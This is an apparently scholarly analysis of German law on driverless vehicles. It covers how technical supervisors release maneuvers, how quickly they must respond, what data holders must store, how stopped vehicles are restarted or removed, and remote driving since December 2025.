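The legal basis for this branch is less certain. Section 1e(3) covers "other" impairments, which suggests that conflicts with traffic rules belong under section 1e(2) number 4, where the vehicle proposes the maneuvers. But the federal government's main example in explaining section 1e(3) was a blocked lane with a solid line. It evidently expected supervisors to be able to prescribe maneuvers in such cases too, at least when the vehicle has no usable proposal.

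In the last case, a pedestrian steps out after the supervisor approves the manoeuvre. If the vehicle has not yet moved, it stays behind the van. If it is already passing, it must brake, and it may stop in the oncoming lane.

Whether the vehicle may continue depends on how one classifies the braking. If it is an ordinary part of driving, the vehicle can let the pedestrian cross and then finish the maneuver under the same release. But if the supervisor prescribed the path, one could also read the braking as a refusal under number 5. The vehicle would then have to enter the minimal risk condition, and might need the supervisor again before continuing. The first reading seems better, because the government expected vehicles to handle brief disturbances alone, and because the oncoming lane is rarely the safest possible place to stop. The Act does not specify how long a release remains valid, so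 the manufacturer and the holder need to settle this in advance.

### Who decides that a traffic rule may be broken

In the van case, the vehicle identifies the conflict with the rules and proposes the breach, and the supervisor decides whether to permit it. The German federal government was reluctant to call this a breach. In its view, the supervisor approves a maneuver that would violate the rules "in the abstract" but is permissible in the particular situation, such as driving around a crashed vehicle through the oncoming lane.

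The government wanted driverless vehicles to follow the rules completely and expected this to reduce accidents. But people resolve many everyday obstructions by cooperating, for instance by letting each other past an obstacle one at a time. The government assumed that vehicles would not initially be able to do this in every case, so it involved a human in these situations.

Sections 1e and 1f do not expressly provide that a release makes the maneuver lawful. The supervisor has to judge whether the maneuver endangers traffic safety, which is a different question from whether a traffic rule permits it. The government's reading that a release makes the maneuver lawful therefore rests on the memorandum and the purpose of the provisions. That reading is probably right, because it would be strange for the law to oblige supervisors to release maneuvers and then treat those maneuvers as offenses.

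Section 1g, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires the holder to store the number and times of releases and any commands sent to the vehicle. The Bundesregierung wanted these records to show whether releases were becoming frequent, which could mean that the vehicle copes poorly with its surroundings. Frequent releases may also point to a problem with the supervisor, who may stop looking closely after approving the same crossing forty times a day.

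The list in section 1g does not include the images the supervisor relied on or the proposals the supervisor rejected. After an accident, an investigator could establish when the supervisor released a maneuver but not necessarily what was on the screen. A holder who wants to be able to defend such decisions would have to keep additional records, within the limits of data protection law.

### Signals from police officers

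In 2021, the Bundesrat wanted section 1e(2) to require expressly that vehicles obey police officers' signs and directions and make way for emergency vehicles using blue lights and sirens. It argued that vehicles had to clear the road immediately in an emergency, and had to recognize officers' signals at junctions and respond as the situation required.

The federal government rejected the addition as unnecessary. It replied that the provisions on police signals and emergency vehicles are traffic rules addressed to whoever drives, and that section 1e(2) number 2 already requires the vehicle to comply with all such rules.

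This was a sound answer to the legal question, but the Bundesrat also worried that vehicles might not be able to comply. The ordinance later addressed that concern in part by requiring vehicles to recognize police signals. These are hard to recognize because officers use gestures, eye contact and improvised signals, and a person in a reflective vest may be an officer or a construction worker.

Under German law, an officer's directions take precedence over road markings. If an officer waves the vehicle past the van, it may lawfully cross the solid line without a release. If it fails to recognize the gesture, it stops and alerts the supervisor, who may recognize the officer on the camera image and release the maneuver. The failure causes a delay but is otherwise harmless.

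Missing a signal to stop is more dangerous, because the vehicle then drives on without alerting the supervisor. The Bundesregierung proposed excluding from the operating area places where a vehicle cannot follow the rules, such as some level crossings without barriers. This does not solve the problem, because a police officer can step into any road.

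## How quickly the supervisor must answer

German law sets no time limit for the technical supervisor's answer. The vehicle must send its requests with "sufficient time reserve" (*mit ausreichender Zeitreserve*), and the supervisor must perform some duties *unverzüglich*, meaning without culpable delay. Both terms are flexible, and what they require in practice depends mainly on whether the vehicle is standing still or moving when it sends the request.

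### Time words without numbers

The Bundesregierung put the following time words into its 2021 bill, and parliament kept them.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Time word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1e(2) number 6 | Vehicle | Report that its functions are impaired | *Unverzüglich* |
| Section 1e(2) number 9 | Vehicle | Signal that it needs a maneuver release or deactivation | With sufficient time reserve |
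| Section 1e(3) number 3 | Vehicle | Ask the supervisor to prescribe a maneuver | With sufficient time reserve |
| Section 1f(2) number 1 | Supervisor | Evaluate and release a maneuver | As soon as the conditions are met |
| Section 1f(2) number 2 | Supervisor | Deactivate the driving function | *Unverzüglich* |
| Section 1f(2) number 3 | Supervisor | Evaluate signals about the vehicle's condition | None |
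| Section 1f(2) number 4 | Supervisor | Contact the passengers and make the scene safe | *Unverzüglich* |

The definition of *unverzüglich* comes from section 121 of the German Civil Code, and lawyers use it in many other fields. It is less strict than "immediately" because it allows reasonable time to check the facts and think. The acceptable delay therefore varies with the task. Deactivation requires no evaluation, so the supervisor probably has only a few seconds to notice the signal and press the button. The supervisor can take a little longer to call the passengers if they are first calling an ambulance to the same vehicle.

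The word "culpable" also makes the test depend on the individual supervisor. A supervisor who was busy with another vehicle's emergency may have acted in time even though the passengers waited four minutes. Whether the holder should have had more people on duty and who is liable for the harm are separate questions.

The duty to release a maneuver begins only once the supervisor can judge the situation, so a supervisor who needs 40 seconds to work out what the cameras show is not late.

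In the memorandum to its bill, the German government explained that the vehicle must signal early enough for the supervisor to fulfill the duties in section 1f(2). The time reserve is therefore long enough if it covers what the supervisor has to do, including evaluating a maneuver before approving it.

In number 9, the phrase "with sufficient time reserve" comes directly after "deactivation", so it could be read as applying only to deactivation. The memorandum also applies it to releases and to signals about the vehicle's condition. This makes more sense, since a release takes more thought than a deactivation.

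The two expressions are circular when read together. The vehicle must leave enough time for a supervisor who acts without culpable delay, and whether a delay is culpable depends partly on how urgent the vehicle's request was. A manufacturer could design a vehicle to need an answer within 15 seconds and sell it to a holder whose control room usually needs 40. Neither could identify the mismatch from any figure in the Act.

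The ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr does not specify how quickly the supervisor must answer either, although it sets other limits in seconds. For example, a vehicle that is turning or crossing must stay more than three seconds away from a calculated collision with traffic that has priority. Under Annex 3, the manufacturer's operating manual must cover the roles and skills needed for operation, the limit values for technical functions, and the measures to take after a disruption, but it need not state the answer time that the design assumes. A careful manufacturer would include that time anyway, and the holder would be wise to ask for it before deciding how many people to put on a shift.

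### Stopping first or asking on the move

When the vehicle reaches the delivery van, it stops first and then asks for help. Numbers 3 and 4 of section 1e(2) and number 14.1 of Annex 1 to the ordinance provide for this order. The German federal government also expected most requests under section 1e(3) to come from stationary vehicles.

A late answer then delays the passengers and the traffic behind, but does not by itself create a new danger, because the vehicle is not approaching anything. If a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour, or one every six seconds, a 30-second wait holds up five vehicles. A two-minute wait holds up 20, which form a queue of about 140 m if each takes up 7 m.

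Such a queue can itself become dangerous. Dix, Helmert and colleagues (2021), in *Autonom und unfallfrei*, describe a driverless car that waits at roadworks for permission to cross a solid line. They argue that by the time the supervisor understands the oncoming traffic, stop-and-go traffic has started to become a jam. Each additional driverless vehicle needs its own permission, and the human drivers stuck behind feel growing pressure to overtake.

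The phrase "sufficient time reserve" fits a different arrangement, in which the vehicle sends its request while it is still moving. A reserve makes sense only if the answer has a deadline, and there is no deadline once the vehicle has stopped at a safe place.

Section 1e(3) supports this arrangement by relaxing the duty in number 3 of section 1e(2) to stop at a conflict with the traffic rules. On this wording, a vehicle could roll toward a traffic light it has detected is broken, request a prescribed maneuver in good time, and pass the light without entering the minimal risk condition. Annex 1 does not rule this out either, because the words "in particular" introduce the case in which the vehicle stops first, so the list is not complete.

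For conflicts with traffic rules, the view that the vehicle should stop before asking the supervisor is better supported. Numbers 3 and 4, Annex 1 and the memorandum all describe this sequence, and a manufacturer who relies on section 1e(3) to keep the vehicle moving has to argue from the wording against the government's expectation. For signals about its own condition, the vehicle normally contacts the supervisor while moving. A shuttle that reports a dirty sensor may still be driving, and number 9 would serve little purpose if the shuttle had to stop before every such report.

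Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) go further, writing in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* that German law does not allow the supervisor's interventions to be time-critical. The Act does not say this explicitly, and the time reserve it requires implies a deadline. But their reading is right about safety if the vehicle always has enough road left to stop without an answer, because missing the deadline then causes an unnecessary stop rather than a crash.

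A vehicle that travels at speed *v*, gives the supervisor a time *T* to answer and brakes at a rate *a* must send its request at least a distance *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) before the place where it would need permission. If it sends the request later than that, it must start braking before *T* is up.

### When nobody answers

The supervisor must actively release a maneuver, and a lack of response never counts as a release. A vehicle that needs a release to continue stays where it is until the supervisor gives one. A vehicle that requests a release while moving must stop when it reaches the point where it could continue only by breaking a rule.

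The vehicle may not proceed without the supervisor's approval, so a lost message, a frozen screen, or an inattentive or absent supervisor has the same effect as a refusal. If the vehicle could proceed unless someone objected within ten seconds, many waits would be shorter, but it could also proceed whenever communication failed.

However, a vehicle that may lawfully continue its journey can do so even if nobody responds to its signal, because the Act does not make an unanswered signal a reason to stop. The shuttle with the dirty sensor, for example, can drive on at reduced speed for as long as its self-monitoring detects no reason to stop. The same applies when a vehicle signals that it needs to be deactivated and nobody responds. A manufacturer can address this by adding a timer that brings the vehicle to the minimal risk condition once the time reserve has run out.

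The ordinance has stricter rules for alerting a driver than for alerting a supervisor. Number 14.2 of Annex 1 covers vehicles that reach the edge of their operating area and continue with a human at the wheel. The prompt to that driver must become steadily more intense, for instance through louder tones or stronger vibration. For the supervisor, the Act requires only a signal that they can see, hear or otherwise perceive. If the alarm is to grow louder, or pass to a colleague after 20 seconds, the control room has to arrange this itself.

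Unlike no answer, a late release still permits the maneuver. But the vehicle checks the traffic again before it sets off, so an outdated release should at worst leave it standing still with permission to go.

### Why the vehicle must avoid collisions alone

Some events happen too fast for the vehicle to ask the supervisor. One example is a test in the ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, in which another vehicle cuts in ahead of the driverless one. The driverless vehicle must be able to avoid a crash if the time to collision, meaning the time until the two would touch if neither changed speed, is above a specified value.

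| Closing speed | Vehicles with standing passengers | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.74 s | 0.48 s |
| 20 km/h | 1.32 s | 0.71 s |
| 30 km/h | 1.90 s | 0.94 s |
| 40 km/h | 2.47 s | 1.18 s |
| 50 km/h | 3.05 s | 1.41 s |
| 60 km/h | 3.63 s | 1.64 s |

The limit values come from the formula *v*/(2*a*) + *τ*/2 + *r*, where *v* is the closing speed, *a* the braking rate, *τ* the time the brakes take to build up to that rate, and *r* the reaction time. For a car that closes in at 50 km/h and brakes at 6 m/s², the limit is 1.16 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 1.41 seconds. Only the last term, which the ordinance sets at 0.1 seconds, is time for deciding.

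The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it entered the lane. Below the limits in the table, the automated vehicle is no longer assumed to be able to prevent the collision under the ordinance, but it must still brake to reduce the harm.

If a supervisor had to approve the braking and needed only five seconds, the answer in the 1.41-second example would arrive more than three and a half seconds after the crash. Even for a bus with standing passengers at the highest closing speed in the table, the whole event lasts less than four seconds. A faster radio link would hardly help, because nearly all of the delay comes from the person.

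The ordinance removes the human from emergency braking in other ways too. It takes its pass criteria from UN Regulation 152, which governs automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, but drops the requirement to warn the driver and the provisions on overriding the system or switching it off. It is also stricter than the regulation, allowing no collision with the test object anywhere in the vehicle's speed range. The test object may be a pedestrian crossing at up to 7 km/h or a cyclist at up to 25 km/h.

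This fits the government's view that the vehicle must handle brief disturbances alone. "Sufficient time reserve" must therefore mean more than a second or two. The vehicle may not pass an event to the supervisor if it needs an immediate answer.

### How far a vehicle travels while it waits

A vehicle could also send requests while it is moving, which would be less urgent than these emergencies but more urgent than requests from a vehicle that has already stopped. Whether such requests are practical depends on how far the vehicle travels while it waits for an answer. The table shows this distance for three waiting times, and how early a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h must send its request so that, if no answer comes, it can still stop gently, braking at 2.4 m/s².

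| Time until the answer | Distance at 30 km/h | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 50 km/h including the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 83 m | 139 m | 179 m |
| 30 s | 250 m | 417 m | 457 m |
| 120 s | 1,000 m | 1,667 m | 1,707 m |

A vehicle's sensors reach a few hundred meters at best, and in a town, bends, parked cars and buses usually block the view well before that. If the supervisor answers within ten seconds, the vehicle can detect an obstacle at the far end of a long straight road, send a request and keep driving while it waits. If the answer takes 30 seconds, the vehicle usually has to send the request before its sensors can detect the obstacle, so the information must come from a map, a traffic report or another vehicle in the fleet. If the answer takes two minutes, requests sent while driving can only cover things known well in advance, such as a closed street, registered roadworks,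 a traffic light the city has reported as broken, or rain forecast for later in the trip.

In most unexpected situations in city traffic, the vehicle therefore has to stop before the supervisor answers. For example, if the delivery van comes into view 60 m ahead, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 2.4 m/s² needs about 40 m to stop. That leaves 20 m, so it must start braking within about one and a half seconds.

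The vehicle can give the supervisor more time to answer by slowing down. Suppose it detects an obstacle 150 m ahead. If it holds 50 km/h, it must begin its gentle stop after about eight seconds. If it first slows to 20 km/h and continues at that speed, it can delay the final braking until about 23 seconds after detection. The supervisor then has almost three times as long, and the passengers may not have to stop at all. However, the vehicle will be driving slowly on an apparently clear road, which may confuse drivers behind it.

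UN Regulation 157, which governs Level 3 lane-keeping systems, provides an example of a time limit. The system keeps driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it begins a minimal risk maneuver, normally at least ten seconds after the request, although it may begin at once after a severe failure. In ten seconds, a car travels 167 m at 60 km/h, the original speed limit for these systems, and 361 m at 130 km/h, which a later amendment permits.

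For events the system can foresee, such as the end of a motorway, the Regulation requires the system to prompt the driver early enough for the car to stop before reaching the event, even if the driver never responds. The same principle would suit the German time reserve, because it would make "sufficient" testable without setting one number for every road and speed.

The ten seconds given to a Level 3 driver are harder to apply to a technical supervisor. The driver sits in the car, feels it move and has only one vehicle to think about. The supervisor may be a hundred kilometers away and may have been looking at something else. But the supervisor only has to make a decision, which the vehicle carries out, while the driver must be ready to steer and brake by the end of the ten seconds.

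The Regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat and able to respond. Neither the Act nor the ordinance requires a comparable check on the supervisor. If the radio link is working but the supervisor has left the room, a driverless vehicle cannot detect this until a request goes unanswered.

### How long people take to understand a scene

Whether a supervisor can realistically answer within 10, 30 or 120 seconds is a question for psychology. In that time, the supervisor must notice the request, open the right images, understand the scene, decide and send the decision. Understanding the scene is probably the hardest step to shorten, because better equipment can speed up the others more easily.

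Psychologists call this understanding situation awareness. In a widely used model by the researcher Mica Endsley, it has three levels. People first perceive the relevant objects, then understand what they mean together, and finally predict what will happen next. At the delivery van, the supervisor has to see the van, the solid line and an oncoming car, realize that the van is parked rather than waiting in a queue, and estimate whether the car will arrive before the vehicle has passed the van.

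Dix and colleagues, from the Technical University of Dresden and the inspection company DEKRA, applied this model to the supervisor while the German act was going through parliament. They drew on published research about drivers who must take over from an automated car, rather than running an experiment. According to that research, drivers need 5 to 8 seconds to perceive a scene and more than 20 seconds to understand it, especially when they have to interpret how other road users are behaving.

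At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 69 to 111 m in the 5 to 8 seconds a person takes to perceive the scene, and at least 278 m in the 20 seconds or more they take to understand it. On these figures, ten seconds are enough to recognize a solid line but not to judge a gap in oncoming traffic. A manufacturer who wants the supervisor to evaluate moving traffic would need to allow about half a minute, including time to notice the request and make the decision.

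The figures are for drivers returning their attention to the road in front of them, not for remote supervisors. A supervisor has not seen the approach to the obstacle, does not feel the vehicle move, and has to combine several camera images into one picture, all of which should add time. But a supervisor may also have advantages, because the vehicle is often stationary and its request can name the problem, for example "lane blocked", so the supervisor knows where to look.

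A supervisor who takes longer can still misjudge. The Dresden analysis cites a 1980 experiment in which drivers' estimates of the speed of oncoming vehicles ranged from 50% too low to 13% too high. If the van's supervisor underestimated by 50%, a car approaching at 50 km/h would seem to be going 25 km/h, and the supervisor would expect it to take 22 seconds to cover 150 m instead of 11.

In another study cited there, people sitting in a car and people sitting on a chair beside it gave distance estimates that differed by up to 29%, although the test was otherwise the same. The Dresden psychologists compare the chair to a seat in a control room. The comparison is loose, since the people on the chair were still looking at the real road, but it suggests that driving experience does not transfer fully to a control room.

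These findings are another reason to let the vehicle choose the exact moment. It can repeatedly measure an oncoming car's speed and distance, while the supervisor's estimate is slower and less precise. Supervisors are more useful for judging things that change slowly, such as whether the van's driver has gone into a building or whether the cones mark a lane that vehicles may use.

Schrank and colleagues tested people at an actual workplace for remote assistance, but with simulated traffic. They knew of no earlier systematic laboratory study of this kind. They excluded seven of the 41 participants because of technical problems with the data. The remaining 34 all had a driving license and a degree in one of the engineering subjects that German law accepts for technical supervisors. They were aged 23 to 31, four were women, and 62% had some experience of monitoring technical systems.

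Each participant handled three kinds of request. In one, the vehicle had stopped at a puddle because the reflections of buildings made it uncertain whether the road was clear. In another, something blocked the lane, and in the third, the vehicle needed a new route. Participants handled these requests with no other task, with an easy memory task, and with a harder one. The memory tasks involved comparing each new item with the one that came one or two steps before it. They stood in for other work that might occupy a supervisor, such as a request from another vehicle.

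The researchers measured reaction time, from when the request appeared on the screen until the participant accepted it, and completion time, from acceptance until the participant resolved the problem. They expected both to increase with mental load. They concluded that participants resolved the scenarios quickly and gained sufficient situation awareness even while doing the memory task.

This is encouraging for routine requests from a vehicle that has stopped, but it does not show how quickly supervisors in a control room will answer. The participants were young, had come for the experiment and knew that requests would appear. A supervisor in the fifth hour of a quiet night shift may take much longer to notice one. A memory task also competes for attention differently than a second vehicle with frightened passengers would, because neglecting the task harms nobody.

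The researchers point to the danger of distraction. They cite the 2016 rail accident at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, where a traffic controller was playing a game on his phone and two trains collided on a single track, killing twelve people. The controller's mistake could put trains on a collision course, but an inattentive supervisor only leaves a driverless vehicle standing after it has stopped itself. This is less dangerous, unless the vehicle has stopped in an unsafe place.

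### What the stored data reveal about delays

Since the law gives no number, an authority that wants to know whether answers come in time has to measure them. Section 1g of the Act obliges the holder to store 13 kinds of data, and Annex 2 to the ordinance specifies the format. Several entries help with measuring the delay:

- the number of maneuver releases and the time of each, to the second
- the state of the radio link, such as its latency (the delay in transmission) and the available bandwidth
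- commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside, with their source, destination and transmission time
- the times at which autonomous driving was switched on and off

The list of recorded data in section 1g and Annex 2 has no separate entry for when the vehicle asks for help. The entry for commands covers only what others send to the vehicle, and the vehicle itself sends the request. Annex 1 comes closer, because its diagrams of the events to record have one mark for when the minimal risk condition is triggered and another for a "request or input" involving the supervisor. But a single mark for requests and inputs does not guarantee that the vehicle records both, and the ordinance treats the list in section 1g and Annex 2 as exhaustive.

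In a hypothetical case, a vehicle triggers the minimal risk condition at 14:03:10, stops, and sends its request at 14:03:18. The supervisor accepts the request at 14:03:50 and releases the maneuver at 14:04:25. From the trigger and release times alone, an authority can calculate the total of 75 seconds but not its three parts: 8 seconds for the vehicle to stop and send the request, 32 seconds before the supervisor accepted it, and 35 seconds for the decision.

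Delays before and after the supervisor accepts a request need different remedies. A long wait for acceptance suggests that the control room has too few people or a poor alarm. A long decision after that suggests bad images, a confusing screen or a difficult location. The latency data can show whether the radio link caused the delay, but they cannot separate the wait for acceptance from the time spent deciding.

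The record is even less useful if the vehicle sends its request while moving, because there may be no minimal risk condition and so no trigger time to count from. An authority would know when the supervisor released the maneuver but not how much of the time reserve was left.

Unanswered requests are another weak point. The holder must store the data when certain events occur, including interventions by the supervisor, accidents and near-accidents, unplanned lane changes and disruptions to operation. An unanswered request leads to no intervention, so the holder would have to record it as a disruption, which seems the right reading when the vehicle is left standing. If the authority counted only requests that led to a release, its statistics would omit the slowest cases.

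The federal government's reasons for the list help explain these gaps. It wanted the data on the radio link to find operating conditions that often lead to critical events, and the data on external commands to detect unlawful interference. These reasons concern the vehicle and its connection, and the government did not mention how quickly the supervisor answers.

A holder can fill the gap by recording four timestamps for each request: when the vehicle sent it, when it appeared on the screen, when someone accepted it and when the answer went out. Schrank and colleagues needed the last three for their two measurements. The slow answers deserve more attention than the average. If a vehicle allows 30 seconds and one answer in ten takes longer, one request in ten still ends in a stop that the time reserve was meant to prevent, even if the average answer takes only 15 seconds.

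## Restarting or removing a stopped vehicle

Section 14(3) of the ordinance (AFGBV) issued by the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr governs restarting or removing a vehicle that has stopped itself. Under its basic rule, the technical supervisor must investigate the stop before ending the minimal risk condition. Different rules apply if the vehicle has a defect or endangers traffic.

### From the stop to the restart

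The duty to contact passengers comes from section 1f(2) of the Road Traffic Act, and the rest of the procedure from the ordinance. Together they give the supervisor four tasks:

1. Contact any passengers and take whatever measures traffic safety requires.
2. Investigate what triggered the minimal risk condition and whether it was necessary.
3. Document the result.
4. End the minimal risk condition, for example by releasing a maneuver.

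The ordinance expressly requires the investigation before the restart but sets no deadline for documenting the result. A control room could arguably release the vehicle and complete the record a minute later. Recording the result first is safer, because another request may arrive before the record is finished.

Whether a stop was necessary is a separate question from what triggered it. If a shuttle misidentifies steam from a manhole as a solid object and stops, the trigger is the supposed obstacle, and the stop was unnecessary. The ordinance sets no consequence for an unnecessary stop. But if this happens at the same manhole every cold morning, the records will show the pattern, and the holder can ask the manufacturer to correct the error.

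The duty to investigate applies to every minimal risk condition, including when a vehicle is waiting behind a delivery van. The investigation may then take only seconds, because the request identifies the problem and the camera image confirms it. But at 20 seconds per record, the paperwork for 90 stops a day takes a supervisor half an hour. A form with preset causes would be quicker, but it would also make it easier to tick a box without checking the cause.

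Section 13(4) requires holders to keep reports on maintenance, inspections and "further examinations" for six months and then delete them. The supervisor's investigation probably falls under this rule, since the ordinance uses the same German word, *Untersuchung*, for "investigation" and "examination".

The ordinance does not expressly require the cause of the stop to be gone before the vehicle restarts, except after a defect. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) cites a different rule in the EU's Implementing Regulation, which lets a fully automated vehicle leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, a human operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. The EU rule is stricter than the German one about what the check must show, but more flexible about who performs it. In Germany, supervisors of vehicles with EU approval must also follow section 14(3),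 but it is unclear whether such a vehicle could restart after a self-check without involving the supervisor.

### After a defect

If a defect in the vehicle triggered the stop, a human must drive it manually until someone has repaired the defect "lastingly" (*nachhaltig*). Until then, the supervisor cannot restart the vehicle by releasing a maneuver. Rebooting a computer to clear a warning is probably not a lasting repair if nobody knows what caused the warning.

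The ordinance does not define a defect. A broken camera washer counts as one, but dirt that the vehicle can wash off hardly does. The rule makes no exception for partial failures. A vehicle that has lost one of two power supplies may still be able to drive, but if that loss triggered the stop, it is not allowed to continue autonomously. The rule therefore cuts short some journeys that would have ended safely, but the supervisor does not have to judge how far a damaged vehicle can be trusted.

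### When the stopped vehicle endangers traffic

If a vehicle stopped in the minimal risk condition endangers the safety and flow of traffic, removing it takes priority over both the investigation and the manual driving rule. The supervisor investigates afterwards, using the stored driving data.

The ordinance does not specify how a stopped vehicle must be removed, though its term, *Abtransport*, suggests a tow truck. A vehicle without a defect could also move under its own power, for instance if the supervisor specifies a maneuver to the next lay-by. A defective vehicle will usually need a tow truck or a manual driver, because its self-monitoring would return it to the minimal risk condition.

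The vehicle must be removed without culpable delay. A supervisor who calls a tow truck at once has probably complied, even if the truck takes 40 minutes to arrive and the lane stays blocked until then. How soon the road is clear depends on what the holder arranged beforehand.

The stored data used in the later investigation need not include camera images, so they may reveal a failed sensor without showing whether an obstacle was real. The ordinance is also inconsistent about who may use the data. Section 15(2) reserves them for the KBA and the competent authority, while section 14(3) requires the supervisor to base the investigation on them. The more specific permission in section 14(3) presumably prevails, but a holder should clarify how the supervisor will get access.

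After an accident, firefighters may reach the vehicle before the holder's staff. The ordinance's list of possible safety measures includes a way for emergency crews to safely shut down the autonomous functions and tell that they are off, so that the vehicle cannot move by itself while they work on it. The crews need shutdown instructions that are kept up to date.

### Manual operation and the staff who travel

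Every driverless vehicle must have some equipment for manual driving, even if it has no steering wheel. Number 4 of Annex 1 allows two arrangements:

- To drive manually above walking pace, the vehicle needs a seat for the driver that meets the usual rules.
- If its manual controls allow no more than walking pace, the driver may stay outside and use a remote control from at most 6 m away, measured in a straight line. The manufacturer must enforce this distance by technical means.

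The ordinance does not specify which point on the vehicle the 6 m is measured from. On a 12 m bus with its receiver at the front, a person standing at the rear would be out of range. The rule also does not require the driver to walk alongside. On a busy road, operating the control from inside may be safer if the view is good enough.

A vehicle without a driver's seat can reach a lay-by 300 m away in three minutes, assuming a walking pace of 6 km/h. A trip to a workshop 8 km away would take 80 minutes and obstruct every road the vehicle used. The holder therefore needs a tow truck for anything beyond a short move.

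Section 14(3) names the technical supervisor as the person who takes over after a defect. Under that provision alone, the supervisor would have to leave the control room, and the other vehicles would have no supervisor. However, Section 14(2) allows the supervisor, with the holder's consent, to use other people who have at least three years' experience in transport or motor vehicles. The manufacturer must train these people at least once a year, and anyone who drives manually also needs a license for that class of vehicle.

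The holder must therefore have qualified people within reach of the whole operating area whenever vehicles are running, even if the control room is in another city. At an average of 30 km/h, they can cover 10 km in 20 minutes. If the operating area has a radius of 15 km, one base in the middle is not enough to reach every vehicle within that time.

### Remote driving since December 2025

Remote driving could save some of these trips. Since 1 December 2025, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) has allowed a person outside a vehicle to steer and brake it on public roads. The rules cover passenger and goods vehicles and expire at the end of November 2030. Each vehicle needs a permit from the KBA and an approved operating area, and both the driver and the control station must be in Germany.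 According to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, authorities may add conditions on speed, weather, operating hours or control station staffing.

The remote driver is legally the driver for as long as they control the vehicle or are required to control it, so someone who leaves the controls mid-trip remains responsible as the driver. A remote driver may drive only one vehicle at a time and must take a breath alcohol test before work. The control station continuously checks that the driver is present and attentive. The vehicle must bring itself to the minimal risk condition if the driver leaves or if an inattentive driver ignores the warnings.

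The ordinance also limits the total transmission delay, from camera to screen and from controls to vehicle, to 0.2 seconds unless the holder takes extra precautions. At the maximum permitted speed of 80 km/h, the vehicle travels 4.4 m in that time. If the delay grows to *t* seconds, the system must calculate a lower speed, *v* × 0.2/*t*, at which the vehicle travels no farther during the delay than it would in 0.2 seconds at its original speed *v*. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, 80 km/h becomes 64 km/h.

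When the connection fails, the vehicle must detect this and reach the minimal risk condition by itself without endangering other road users. But the ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Verkehr allows it to do so with automation below the standard that the Road Traffic Act sets even for Level 3. A simple system may not be able to find a safe place to stop, and the simulation cited by Brettin and colleagues suggested that simply braking in a straight line can cause a rear-end collision. A manufacturer who relies on such a stop would have trouble showing that it endangers nobody. The ordinance also requires redundant data transmission, which should make complete connection failures rarer.

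Remote driving may resume only after someone has identified and eliminated the cause of the stop. Alternatively, someone can get in and drive the vehicle away. If the vehicle stops in a gap in radio coverage, the cause persists while it stays there, so someone may have to travel to it.

| | Technical supervision | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The vehicle | The remote driver |
| Vehicles per person | Several, if the supervisor can fulfil the duties for each | One at a time |
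| General speed limit in the ordinance | None | 80 km/h |
| Limit on transmission delay | No figure | 0.2 seconds, with lower speeds if it is longer |
| Automatic check on the person's attention | Not required | Continuous |
| If the connection fails | The Level 4 vehicle stops itself | The vehicle stops itself, possibly with simpler automation |
| Before a restart | The supervisor investigates the trigger and the necessity of the stop | Someone identifies and eliminates the cause |

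### Whether a remote driver may recover a Level 4 vehicle

The remote driving ordinance has no provision on recovering a Level 4 vehicle, and it does not change the Road Traffic Act's rules on autonomous driving. Whether a remote driver may take over depends mainly on why the vehicle stopped.

After a defect, a remote operator almost certainly may not drive the vehicle. Section 14(3) of the AFGBV requires manual driving that complies with Annex 1, so the driver must be in the vehicle or within 6 m of it. The remote driving ordinance has a similar effect, because it allows remote driving to begin only after the system has completed a diagnosis and found no safety-related faults.

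If there is no defect, a remote driver could plausibly take over a vehicle that has approval under both ordinances. The vehicle would need remote driving equipment, a separate KBA permit, and an approved remote driving area that includes its location. The technical supervisor would still have to investigate the stop first, unless the vehicle endangered traffic. Remote driving could help at roadworks that the vehicle cannot interpret but a human driver can. Since neither ordinance expressly permits switching to remote driving, a holder who plans to rely on it should ask the authorities beforehand.

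### The argument that human help is paradoxical

In their August 2026 preprint, the engineers Kröger and Brettin question whether a human should have this job at all. They call the arrangement paradoxical because developers created automated driving to eliminate human error as the main cause of accidents, yet rely on a human to compensate when the automation fails. Brettin was also the first author of the proposal for a separate system that performs only the minimal risk maneuver.

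Kröger and Brettin's argument depends on how hard the task is. The operator has to understand an unfamiliar scene, check that the cause of the stop is gone, and decide whether to leave the vehicle where it is, return it to traffic or move it slowly to a better place. The call may come when the operator has had little to do for hours or is already helping another vehicle. Most of the information comes from the vehicle whose system has just reached its limits. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes likely, although they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

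A vehicle standing in a motorway lane needs to move as soon as possible, but a damaged vehicle may swerve into the next lane, and the connection may break while it is moving. On the hard shoulder, waiting is often safer than rejoining traffic. A vehicle that accelerates from a standstill at 2.4 m/s² needs about nine seconds and 103 m to reach 80 km/h. In that time, a car approaching at 130 km/h covers about 334 m and is still gaining on it. The operator may therefore have good reason to leave a fully working vehicle there.

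Kröger and Brettin propose that the vehicle take over more of this work by checking its own condition, planning how to leave the minimal risk condition, and carrying out the plan. To make this reliable, they want backup systems for the whole chain of equipment, including the power supply. Where possible, the backups should differ in design so that one fault cannot disable them all. They take this principle partly from nuclear power, where identical emergency generators can fail for the same reason. They also suggest keeping vehicles off roads where a stop would leave them at unacceptable risk.

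They believe such a system is technically feasible, but expect higher costs and some remaining uncertainty. Until it exists, they consider outside help indispensable, at least while automated vehicles are being introduced. Their paper therefore does not support dropping the German supervision requirement now.

Their evidence is also limited. They compiled a list of nearly 30 reasons why a vehicle might stop itself, ranging from flash ice to passengers interfering with the controls. For five of these, groups of up to eight experts drew "scenario trees" in two brainstorming sessions. A scenario tree starts from one cause, such as a failed power supply, and branches at yes-or-no questions until it reaches a possible outcome. The experts assigned no probabilities to the branches, and the paper contains no data from vehicles in service and no tests of operators.

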